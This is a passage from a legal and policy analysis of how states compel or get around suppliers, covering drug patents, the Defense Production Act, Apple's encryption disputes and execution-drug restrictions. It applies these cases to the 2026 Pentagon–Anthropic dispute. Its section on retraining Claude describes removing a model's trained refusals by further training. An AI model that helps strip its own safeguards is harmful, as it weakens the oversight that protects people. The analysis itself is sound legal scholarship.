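The atomic rules come closest to the present dispute over AI, because the state wanted a technology for weapons and removed any private right that could have blocked it. Leo Szilard had already tried to use a patent to keep the technology under control. He applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and later assigned it to the Admiralty so that it would stay secret. That condition depended on the government's willingness to keep it. Under the 1946 act, an American inventor with similar worries could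 not have used a patent to keep an invention out of a bomb.

*Cipro.* In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, the US government wanted a large stock of Cipro, an antibiotic patented by Bayer. Some politicians urged the government to buy generic copies under section 1498, and Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to buy from other manufacturers unless Bayer lowered its price. Within days, Bayer agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from about $1.77. Canada's health department had gone further and ordered around a million tablets from a generic company, but it backed down and made a deal with Bayer.

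Bayer kept its exclusive right but cut its price by nearly half, so this was a compromise over money, like Abbott's concession over Norvir. Still, the case shows that a government with an undoubted legal power can get results within days by threatening to use it. Petitioners for march-in, a power that no agency has ever exercised, generally waited months before being refused.

### Drug licences in Brazil and India

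Brazil promised free treatment to people with HIV, and by 2007 about 75,000 of them were taking efavirenz, a drug patented by Merck. The government was paying $1.59 a tablet and asked to pay 65 cents, the price Merck had offered Thailand. Merck offered about $1.10, a 30 percent discount. On 4 May 2007 President Lula signed a five-year compulsory licence for public non-commercial use, with a royalty of 1.5 percent. Brazil began importing Indian generics at about 45 cents a tablet, of which Merck received less than one cent.

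India's licence for Nexavar, a Bayer drug for liver and kidney cancer, went to a private competitor. Natco, a generic drug company, applied to the patent office after Bayer refused it a voluntary licence. In March 2012 the controller of patents granted the application on three grounds: Bayer was supplying only about 2 percent of the patients who needed the drug, its price was not reasonably affordable, and it was not making the drug in India. Bayer charged 280,428 rupees for a month's treatment, and Natco was to charge 8,880, or 97 percent less. The controller set a royalty of 6 percent of Natco's net sales. A year later an appeal board raised it to 7 percent, which is 622 rupees per month of treatment at Natco's price. Bayer lost its further appeals.

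Other states have set similar or lower rates. Indonesia and Thailand chose 0.5 percent for HIV drugs, and Malaysia chose 4 percent. These percentages apply to the generic price, so both the lower price and the low rate reduce the patent owner's income.

Merck and Bayer both lost the power to decide who could supply their drugs. The Indian controller allowed Natco to sell the drug only in India and only for the two cancers, and required it to give the drug free to at least 600 needy patients a year. A compulsory licence can therefore limit use, but here the state chose the limits. If a government licensed an AI invention this way, it might well forbid some uses for its own reasons. The developer would have to persuade the government to include the developer's limits, after failing to do so before the licence.

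### How often states use the power

Counts of compulsory licences vary with the definition, partly because threats and discounts are hard to classify. *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration* (Beall and Kuhn, 2012) counts episodes in which a government publicly considered or issued a licence, including those that ended in a discount or a voluntary deal. It reports 24 verified episodes in 17 countries from January 1995 to June 2011. Most happened between 2003 and 2005, and most concerned HIV.

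't Hoen and colleagues (2018) found many more in *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities in the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, 2001–2016*. They looked for every use of the exceptions that TRIPS allows, including routine purchases of medicines that had attracted no publicity. They identified 176 possible instances in 89 countries. One hundred were compulsory licences or public non-commercial use. Another 40 relied on an exemption that lets the poorest countries delay enforcing drug patents. States carried out 152 of the 176, or 86 percent.

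Together, the two counts suggest that poor and middle-income states fairly commonly override drug patents when they want to buy a medicine. But 137 of the 176 instances concerned HIV drugs, which generic makers in India were ready to supply. A high success rate with widely copied pills is weak evidence that states could do the same with technologies that only one or two companies can make.

The usual objection to compulsory licences is that they discourage invention. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested the related question of how such licences affected invention in the country that issued them. After the US entered the First World War, its government seized German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act and let American firms license them. Moser and Voena compared nearly 130,000 chemical patents across narrow fields of technology. In fields where American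 firms had received licences, patenting by American inventors rose by about 20 percent relative to other fields.

The gain took years to appear and was strongest in the 1930s. One likely reason is that the licences alone did not teach American firms how to make the products. Du Pont, for example, recruited chemists from German dye makers. The study also covers only one wartime seizure, which German companies could treat as exceptional. If they had expected their patents to be taken every few years, they might have invested less or kept more of their methods secret. AI developers already rely heavily on secrecy, so it would be easy for them to keep more of their methods secret.

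### What a patent licence leaves out

Efavirenz was a simple pill, but Brazil's public laboratory did not deliver its own version until early 2009, nearly two years after the compulsory licence. Until then, Brazil relied on Indian companies that already knew how to make the drug.

Covid vaccines were much harder to copy. In October 2020 Moderna announced that it would not enforce its Covid-related patents during the pandemic, which gave other manufacturers much of what a compulsory licence would have given them. But it did not share its production methods or send engineers to help. Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, set out to make a similar vaccine from public information. It produced a laboratory-scale version in early 2022, over a year after Moderna's went into use, and that version still had to go through clinical trials.

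The European Parliament drew a lesson from this while the EU was writing a law on compulsory licences in crises. Medicines Law & Policy's *The European Parliament has now explicitly acknowledged the know how problem too* (2024) quotes its view that for complex products a patent licence is "often insufficient". In the position it adopted in March 2024, the European Parliament (2024) wanted the European Commission, the EU's executive, to be able to require the disclosure of trade secrets. According to the Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations*, a summary of the committee report behind that position, the Commission would have ordered disclosure only where strictly necessary. The licensee could have used the secrets only to make the crisis products, and would have had to protect them from third parties. The owner would have received payment.

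The proposal failed in the negotiations with the member states. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) does not oblige an owner to disclose trade secrets (Article 2). The regulation took effect on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. It lets the Commission grant a licence valid throughout the EU, but only if the EU has formally declared a crisis and neither a voluntary agreement nor other means could secure the product in time. The Commission names the patents and the licensee, and sets the payment, the duration and the maximum quantity. In setting the payment, it considers the economic value of the licensed activity and any public money that helped to develop the invention. The licence ends automatically when the crisis ends.

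The regulation would be of little use against an AI developer's conditions. It covers patents and some closely related rights but does not change the law on software copyright or trade secrets. It also excludes defence-related products, so it would not apply to a dispute about weapons. Under Article 13, owners must not undermine the licensing process, but the regulation's fines, up to €300,000, apply only to licensees. An owner who stayed silent about how to make a product would probably not break any rule.

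A state could try to take the secrets themselves. In the US, section 1498 covers patents, copyrights, plant varieties, semiconductor chip layouts and certain designs. It does not mention trade secrets, so the government would need authority from another statute. The main constitutional precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data in order to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

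The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, a statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 the statute explicitly allowed such use, and the Court held that a company that still submitted data to get permission to sell a pesticide had accepted those terms. In either case, Monsanto could not get an injunction to stop the agency and could only sue for compensation afterwards.

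A government could apply this reasoning to AI by making access to a model's weights a condition of a contract or permit. A developer that accepted would probably have no takings claim. The government's position would be weaker if it demanded the weights from every company that sold AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the sale of raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. Selling software to the public looks more like selling raisins than like registering a dangerous pesticide, although a court might see very capable AI models differently.

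The price would also depend on what the government did with the secret. If an agency ran the weights only on its own systems, the developer could keep selling its service, and a court might award no more than the value of a licence. If the government passed the weights to competitors, it could destroy most of their value.

Owners can also respond by withholding new products. When Thailand issued a compulsory licence for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra in 2007, Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there, though it later reversed its decision on one of them. An AI developer could withhold its next model in the same way, and because models improve so quickly, this might put a government at a disadvantage within months. To prevent that, the government would have to order the company to keep supplying its models, which a compulsory patent licence cannot do.

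## Powers to compel supply or to change a product

The US government can order a company to supply it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Such an order can cover a running AI service, but it doesn't transfer ownership. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to take ownership of a developer's model weights would need another statute.

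The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Under Title III, the government helps companies expand production through loans, subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII contains definitions and supporting powers, such as the power to demand information. President Biden used Title VII in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on how they trained and tested their most capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

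### What Title I allows

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that a priority order would give the government the same AI service as everyone else, only sooner. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 such orders a year. Most outrank only commercial work, but orders for a few urgent programmes have a higher rating and outrank everything else.

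The president can also require a company to accept an order. Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. The statute grants it "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress mainly wanted to stop companies from avoiding the priority requirement by refusing government orders. The federal emergency and homeland security agencies read the statute more broadly, and think they can make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't normally make.

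Allocation is a separate power to control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. The president may allocate them "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires. Before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as required for any use of Title I, although the statute requires them only for controlling the civilian market.

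The Commerce Department's regulations let a company refuse a priority order on several grounds. Three of them could matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

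The own-use ground might protect a model that a developer runs internally and has never sold. But the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order despite any of these grounds for refusing it.

Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, but its executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would be in contempt.

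A company is not liable for harm that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this rule to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because officials had informally pressed it to put Vietnam War work first.

The protection doesn't guarantee that the government will reimburse a company that gets sued anyway. Chemical companies made Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam, under contracts backed by the Act. They settled a lawsuit by veterans for $180 million in 1984, and two of them asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). An AI developer that supplied a model for surveillance under an order would probably still have a defence against people harmed by the surveillance, which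 weakens one commercial reason to refuse but doesn't address a moral objection.

### How presidents have used the Act

During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein cites research by James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US military's highest court, finding that presidents have barely used allocation since. Priority orders, in contrast, became a routine part of defence buying.

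Presidents have rarely used Title I against an unwilling supplier. One example came in January 2001, when gas suppliers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. President Clinton ordered them to continue, relying partly on the Act, and President Bush briefly extended the order. The suppliers objected because the utility might not pay, so an assurance of payment would have met their objection.

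During the Covid pandemic, the government often used the Act on companies that were already cooperating. In March 2020 President Trump directed his health secretary to make General Motors accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. The company had already started preparing to make them, and within two weeks it had a $489 million contract for 30,000. The Trump and Biden administrations also used the Act to put vaccine contracts ahead of other work.

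3M resisted more when the White House used the Act in April 2020 to demand N95 masks and also asked it to stop exporting masks to Canada and Latin America. The company objected publicly that health workers there depended on them. A few days later, they agreed that 3M would keep exporting and would import 166.5 million masks over three months from its factories, mainly in China. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then used the allocation power to restrict exports of masks and other protective equipment, but exempted many manufacturers with long-standing foreign customers.

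More recently, the government has used the Act mostly to spend money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III funding for oil refineries, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in its 2027 budget. Neither the spending nor the pandemic orders settled whether the government could use Title I to remove a supplier's limit on what the customer does with a product.

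### Claude without the contract's restrictions

That question arose on 24 February 2026, when Hegseth threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the Act. Rozenshtein published his analysis the next day. He distinguished an order to supply the existing Claude model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions from an order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests.

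He thought the government probably wanted only the contractual restrictions gone. In that case, much would depend on whether Claude without those restrictions was the same product. The government could argue that it was, since the model's weights and abilities would be the same. Anthropic could reply that it sells a service with restrictions and doesn't offer an unrestricted one to anyone. It could then invoke the rule that lets a company refuse orders for things it doesn't supply.

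The government has good answers to this. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual limit, as the district court later found, so removing it would require no engineering work. Anthropic already adjusts its restrictions for some government customers, which makes it harder to argue that a fixed set of restrictions is part of the product. If Anthropic relied on its established terms of sale, the Commerce Department could direct it to accept the order anyway.

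The government could also avoid the argument about priority orders by using allocation, which covers services as well as materials and lets the president act "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. A government lawyer could argue that this wording plainly covers conditions about permitted uses. Rozenshtein thinks this breadth arguably helps the government's case, but he agrees with Charlie Bullock, who had also analysed how the Act applies to AI, that neither side would win easily.

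Biden's use of the Act also helps the government a little. Because a president has already applied it to AI developers, Anthropic would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But Biden asked for information, and a power to collect information doesn't imply a power to dictate the terms of a sale.

Anthropic's best reply is probably that the allocation power is for dividing limited supplies. A government that already has Claude isn't short of it, and giving the Pentagon wider rights doesn't take the model away from anyone else. The regulations also forbid a supplier to impose worse terms on a priority order than on a comparable commercial one, which implies that its ordinary terms will usually apply. On this reading, the Act lets the government have its orders filled first but doesn't let it set new contract terms.

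A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear authority from Congress before they accept that an agency has a vast power. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine offers Anthropic limited help, because Congress clearly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct private companies. It would help more the further the government's demand went beyond priority access to an existing product.

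Another problem for the government was that Hegseth was threatening to call Anthropic a supply chain risk while also claiming that national defence required its technology. He could perhaps have argued that the restrictions were the risk and that an order would remove it. Still, a judge might have wondered why the government needed to compel supply from a company it was prepared to exclude.

### An order to retrain the model

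An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A model trained to help with requests it now refuses looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly oblige companies to make new products. Baker argues that Congress should have written such a duty into the Act if it meant to create one. The government's main textual argument is that the Act defines services to include developing a critical technology item, and that retraining a model is development.

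A developer could also object on free speech grounds. If its training choices are like an editor's choices, forcing it to remove a model's trained limits on use for weapons or surveillance could compel it to express values it rejects, which the First Amendment generally forbids. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

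Even a valid order might not produce a good model. The developer's researchers could do the minimum the order required, and a court would struggle to tell reluctant work from an honest failure. An agency with access to the weights might do better to remove the refusals itself by further training. It might then need to compel only the supply of the model without contractual restrictions.

### How the threat ended

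Hegseth never issued the order. The government dropped Anthropic as a supplier instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act could force a developer to remove a use condition, let alone retrain a model.

If he had issued one, the company would probably have complied under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and gone to court within days to block the order. Unless a judge acted quickly, the government might have had some use of the unrestricted model before any ruling.

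The threat may still have helped the government. Baker has pointed out that a potential power can be enough to get a result through negotiation, and Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty may itself have been useful to Hegseth. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, though they may have had other reasons, such as the value of the contracts. The threat failed with Anthropic, but a similar one had made Bayer give way on Cipro within days, perhaps because Bayer had only money to lose.

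### Expiry and proposed changes

Title I of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set that date, and President Trump signed it on 2 September. Congress usually renews the Act, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The protection from liability has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

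The main reauthorisation bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. It would also limit the president's use of Title I's priority powers to dealing with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present he needs only to judge that an order would promote national defence. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026.

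This change would have given Anthropic another argument against an order, because Hegseth would have had to connect his demand to an emergency. The argument might have been weak, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are usually in force at once. The bill's changes to Title I concern when a president may use it and who administers it, so they wouldn't settle whether an order can override a supplier's limits on use.

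In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed including an extension in the annual defence bill. Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered a version of the DPA Modernization Act. Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed only to change the date to 30 September 2031, which would have settled none of the questions about AI.

### Three disputes over compulsion

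Courts have dealt with government compulsion in other settings, but often without reaching the point that would matter most to an AI developer.

| Dispute | What the state wanted | What judges decided | What they never decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel mills, 1952 | To run the mills during a threatened strike | The president had no power to seize them on his own authority | Whether he could have used existing seizure statutes |
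| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Software to help unlock a phone | One magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, and another refused an order in a separate case | Whether the order to write software would survive Apple's challenge |
| Apple and Britain, since 2025 | Continued access to encrypted cloud data | The government could not keep the order's existence secret | Whether the order is lawful (still pending) |

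In April 1952, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared that a strike would cut off supplies for the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize property in labour disputes and decided against it. After the ruling, the owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

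Truman could have tried to act under either of two statutes. The Defense Production Act still included a requisition power, and the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to take over a plant whose owner refused an order for military supplies. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either law, and it called the Defense Production Act's procedure too slow for the crisis. The Court therefore did not decide how far a president could go under either law.

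The Selective Service provision is still in force and covers plants, mines and other facilities that supply the armed forces with articles or materials. Nobody knows whether a court would apply it to a company that provides an AI model, and seizing a data centre would not by itself give the government the engineers who run it.

Hegseth was relying on an act of Congress, so *Youngstown* would not have decided a case over his threat. It would have mattered if a court had found that Title I did not allow the order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The government would therefore have struggled to argue that the president could issue the order anyway, especially since Congress had let the requisition power expire.

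*Apple and the FBI.* In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but it did not know the passcode, and repeated wrong guesses might have caused the phone to erase its data. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

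Apple refused and asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the software would endanger other iPhone users and that forcing its engineers to write code would violate the First Amendment. The *New York Times* reported that some of those engineers were considering resigning if Apple lost.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them do their work. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge refused to use that law to make Apple help unlock an older iPhone, even though unlocking it would not have required new software. He found that Congress had chosen not to give the government the power it wanted. His decision did not bind other courts.

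On 21 March, a day before the hearing in the San Bernardino case, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a method for getting into the phone. A week later it reported that the FBI had got in, and the judge cancelled her order. In April the government dropped its appeal in the New York case after someone gave it the passcode. Apple did not have to write the software, but it did not get a ruling that would protect it from a similar order in future.

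In effect, the state got around the condition. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its outside contractors for help until days before it went to court, when one of them was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution. A government may have similar alternatives with AI. If so, courts may rarely decide whether it can compel a developer.

Rozenshtein considers the Apple cases the closest comparison to an order to retrain Claude, but notes that the government would have a stronger legal position under the Defense Production Act. Title I of that Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the courts' other powers. The FBI also wanted Apple to weaken a security feature, which could have affected many customers. A retrained model that ran only on the Pentagon's systems would affect Anthropic's other customers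 less, though it would still conflict with the company's reasons for limiting how Claude is used.

*Apple and Britain.* Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. The company generally may not reveal that it has received one. In early 2025 the government gave Apple such a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups and other data only on users' devices. Without those keys, Apple can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request.

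Apple stopped offering the feature to British users that February and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The US government also objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued another order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new demand covered only users in Britain.

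The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. The government still did not want to confirm or deny that it had issued a notice. Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

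On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, but kept the notice's contents secret. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), described extensive press reports and statements by US officials about the notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorised some of the press briefings, and found that official confirmation would tell criminals little they did not already know.

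The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act can't be used to regulate the security features it offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The parties aim for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The government holds that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

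Apple has refused to build what it calls a back door, but it has partly given the government what it wanted by no longer offering the feature to new British users. Apple holds the keys to those users' backups and can hand over data in response to a lawful request. Existing users still had the protection in November 2026, although Apple has told them they will eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud. Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature.

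An AI developer that withdrew a model from a country would also deny it to that country's government, so the developer would have more leverage than Apple had. But Apple could withdraw one feature from Britain and keep offering it elsewhere. An American developer under orders from its own government could not withdraw in the same way, because its staff, offices and much of its computing equipment are within that government's reach.

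## Suppliers that restricted how states used their products

Drug companies have tried since 2011 to keep their products out of American execution chambers. They willingly sold the same drugs to hospitals and objected to only one use, so their dispute with the states is more like a dispute over an AI usage policy than most of the patent cases are. Google, SpaceX and Microsoft have each had a similar dispute over military use. No government ordered any of these suppliers to provide a product, so the cases mainly show what a state can do by buying elsewhere, hiding its purpose or paying for different terms.

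### The drug makers' restrictions

For decades most states with the death penalty executed prisoners with three hospital drugs, given in sequence: sodium thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide to paralyse the muscles, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Thiopental was the first to run short. Hospira, its only American maker, planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted an assurance that none of it would be used in executions. Hospira could not promise that because it did not control what its wholesalers' customers did with the drug, so it stopped making thiopental in January 2011.

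That December the European Commission added thiopental, pentobarbital and similar anaesthetics to an EU regulation on goods that could be used for torture or execution. Exporters now needed a permit, and national authorities had to refuse one if they had reasonable grounds to think the drugs might be used in an execution. *Pfizer restriction cuts off last source of execution drugs* attributes part of the fall in executions to a "European export ban", but exports for medical use remained legal. EU law thus supported European companies that refused to supply prisons, whereas an American AI developer in a dispute with the US government has no such legal support.

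Several states replaced thiopental with pentobarbital, which they bought from the Danish company Lundbeck. In July 2011 Lundbeck stopped selling the drug through ordinary wholesalers and began shipping it directly to approved buyers, who had to promise in writing not to resell it. Other companies set up their own controls, and by May 2016 more than 20 had done so, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* (2016).

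Pfizer acquired several possible execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. On 13 May 2016 it restricted sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers (Pfizer, 2016). These buyers had to agree not to resell the drugs to prisons for lethal injections, according to Prison Legal News' *Pfizer Deals Blow to Lethal Injections*, and Pfizer promised to monitor sales. All 25 companies with FDA approval to make potential execution drugs had by then said they opposed this use, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016).

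Like Lexmark's, these restrictions were contract terms that bound only the buyers who had agreed to them. A drug maker also had no way to disable a vial after selling it.

### Lawsuits in Arkansas and Nevada

Arkansas planned to execute eight men in eleven days in April 2017, before its supply of the sedative midazolam expired. It had bought the paralytic vecuronium bromide, another of its execution drugs, from the distributor McKesson. The Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that tracks executions, reports that the manufacturer told McKesson the sale had violated their distribution agreement. McKesson sued to recover the drug, alleging that Arkansas had misled it into believing the drug was for medical use. A McKesson salesman testified that the prison official who placed the order never mentioned lethal injection. The official had not kept the text messages between them, according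 to FindLaw.

On 19 April a county judge barred Arkansas from using the drug. The Arkansas Supreme Court suspended her order the next day. McKesson (2017) said it had done "all we can do at this time" to get the drug back. Arkansas executed four of the eight men by the end of the month, and the other four won stays on other grounds. A judge later rejected the state's claim that it was immune from McKesson's lawsuit, but iNFOnews reports that by then the state had too few drugs left to execute anyone.

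One manufacturer had more success in Nevada. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals, with Alvogen's midazolam, Hikma's fentanyl and a paralytic made by Sandoz. Alvogen had written to state officials in April 2018 to object to the use of its products in executions. Its lawyer, quoted in CBS News' *Scott Dozier case*, said the state hid its purpose by having the midazolam shipped to a pharmacy in Las Vegas instead of the prison in Ely.

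Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez blocked Nevada from using Alvogen's drug hours before the execution scheduled for 11 July, finding that the state had acted in "bad faith" and used "subterfuge". She refused the same protection to Hikma and Sandoz, although the state's conduct disturbed her. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, she did so because neither company had shown that it had sales controls in place with the distributor, Cardinal Health, when Nevada bought the drugs.

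Dozier killed himself in prison in January 2019. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Dismissing Appeals* (2019) ended the state's appeal without deciding who was right, because no execution was pending and the midazolam would soon expire. In a later settlement, Nevada returned the expired drugs for a refund. The state did not use Alvogen's drug in an execution, but no higher court had confirmed that a supplier could go to court to enforce a condition against that use.

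In August 2018 a third company, Fresenius Kabi, asked a federal court to stop Nebraska from using drugs that the company believed it had made in an execution. The judge refused, partly because the state's voters had chosen in 2016 to restore the death penalty, and the execution took place within days. In this case a court did weigh a supplier's condition against a public interest that the state had claimed.

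Alvogen had an advantage because it had objected in writing and could point to restrictions on its sales. An AI developer that sells through a cloud provider or defence contractor might need similar evidence, such as a limit in the intermediary's contract and direct notice to the agency. A usage policy on its website might not be enough.

### How states went on executing

The companies enforced their restrictions by tracing drugs back to whoever had sold them, so many states made suppliers' names secret. JURIST's *Arkansas Supreme Court rules state must identify execution drug manufacturers* (2018) reports that Arkansas could keep secret the names of third parties who obtained the drugs but still had to name the makers. In 2019, legislators made the makers' names secret too.

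South Carolina's experience suggests that secrecy helped states buy execution drugs. The state executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, and court challenges to its other execution methods account for some of that delay. But its drugs had also expired in 2013, and it spent years looking for a seller. Legislators passed a law in May 2023 that kept sellers' identities secret, and by that September the state had obtained pentobarbital. Some companies seem to have feared publicity more than they objected to executions.

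States also got execution drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order from raw ingredients and so don't need a finished product from a large manufacturer. Texas has used compounded pentobarbital since 2013. When Pfizer announced its restrictions, Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* predicted that they would cause trouble for the states that used several drugs but have little effect on the handful that used only one.

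The FDA does not approve compounded drugs, and secrecy makes their quality hard to check. In November 2026, lawyers and a group of legislators asked Indiana's governor to delay the execution of Jeffrey Weisheit because of concerns about the drug's supplier. The state executed him anyway (Death Penalty Information Center, *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers*, 2026).

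States also changed their execution drugs. Florida adopted a combination based on the anaesthetic etomidate in 2017, and Nebraska used the opioid fentanyl in 2018. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* describes such mixtures as experimental. Reprieve campaigns against the death penalty and helped persuade companies to adopt their controls.

Finally, some states approved execution methods that needed no drugs. Associated Press' *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016) lists laws allowing the electric chair in Tennessee, firing squads in Utah and nitrogen gas in Oklahoma if drugs were unavailable. Alabama carried out the first nitrogen execution in January 2024. By the end of 2025, it had executed seven prisoners with the gas and Louisiana had executed one. Three of the largest American makers of medical nitrogen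 said in 2024 that they would not supply it for executions. But nitrogen makes up most of the air and has many industrial sellers, so a boycott would be much harder to sustain than one of an anaesthetic with a single maker.

### What the execution numbers show

| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 |
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2015 | 28 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 47 |
| 2026, to November | 39 |

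The annual number of executions had already fallen by more than half from its 1999 peak before Hospira stopped making thiopental, so the drug restrictions can't explain most of the decline. They probably contributed to the further fall after 2010. Ohio, for example, postponed all its executions in 2015 because it could not get drugs. But juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, several states abolished or suspended the death penalty, and the pandemic delayed executions in 2020 and 2021.

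Florida accounts for much of the recent rise in executions, so the rise does not mean that the companies have relaxed their restrictions. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports 153 executions from 2022 to November 2026, and subtracting the earlier years gives the 39 for 2026. Florida executed 19 people in 2025 and had executed 20 in 2026 by 19 November, a state record according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026). Executions in the rest of the country fell from 28 in 2025 to about 19 in 2026, with some weeks of the year left. The national total therefore depends heavily on how many death warrants Florida's governor signs.

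The totals show that the restrictions have not stopped a state that was determined to execute people and willing to change its methods. They can't show whether any one company kept its product out of executions, because states hide where their drugs come from. Ohio, however, has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, has said that drug companies might stop selling the state medicines for its other needs if it diverted them to executions. The companies had leverage there because the state also depended on them for hospital drugs.

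Overall, the states found ways around the condition. Most makers kept their restrictions and gave up a tiny market, which gained them some delay and considerable distance from executions. That may have been enough for a company that mainly wanted to protect its reputation.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had far less time to impose a condition. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find objects in drone video. Google supplied technology through a contractor, ECS Federal. Its executives played the deal down as worth $9 million, but according to The Intercept (2018), they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

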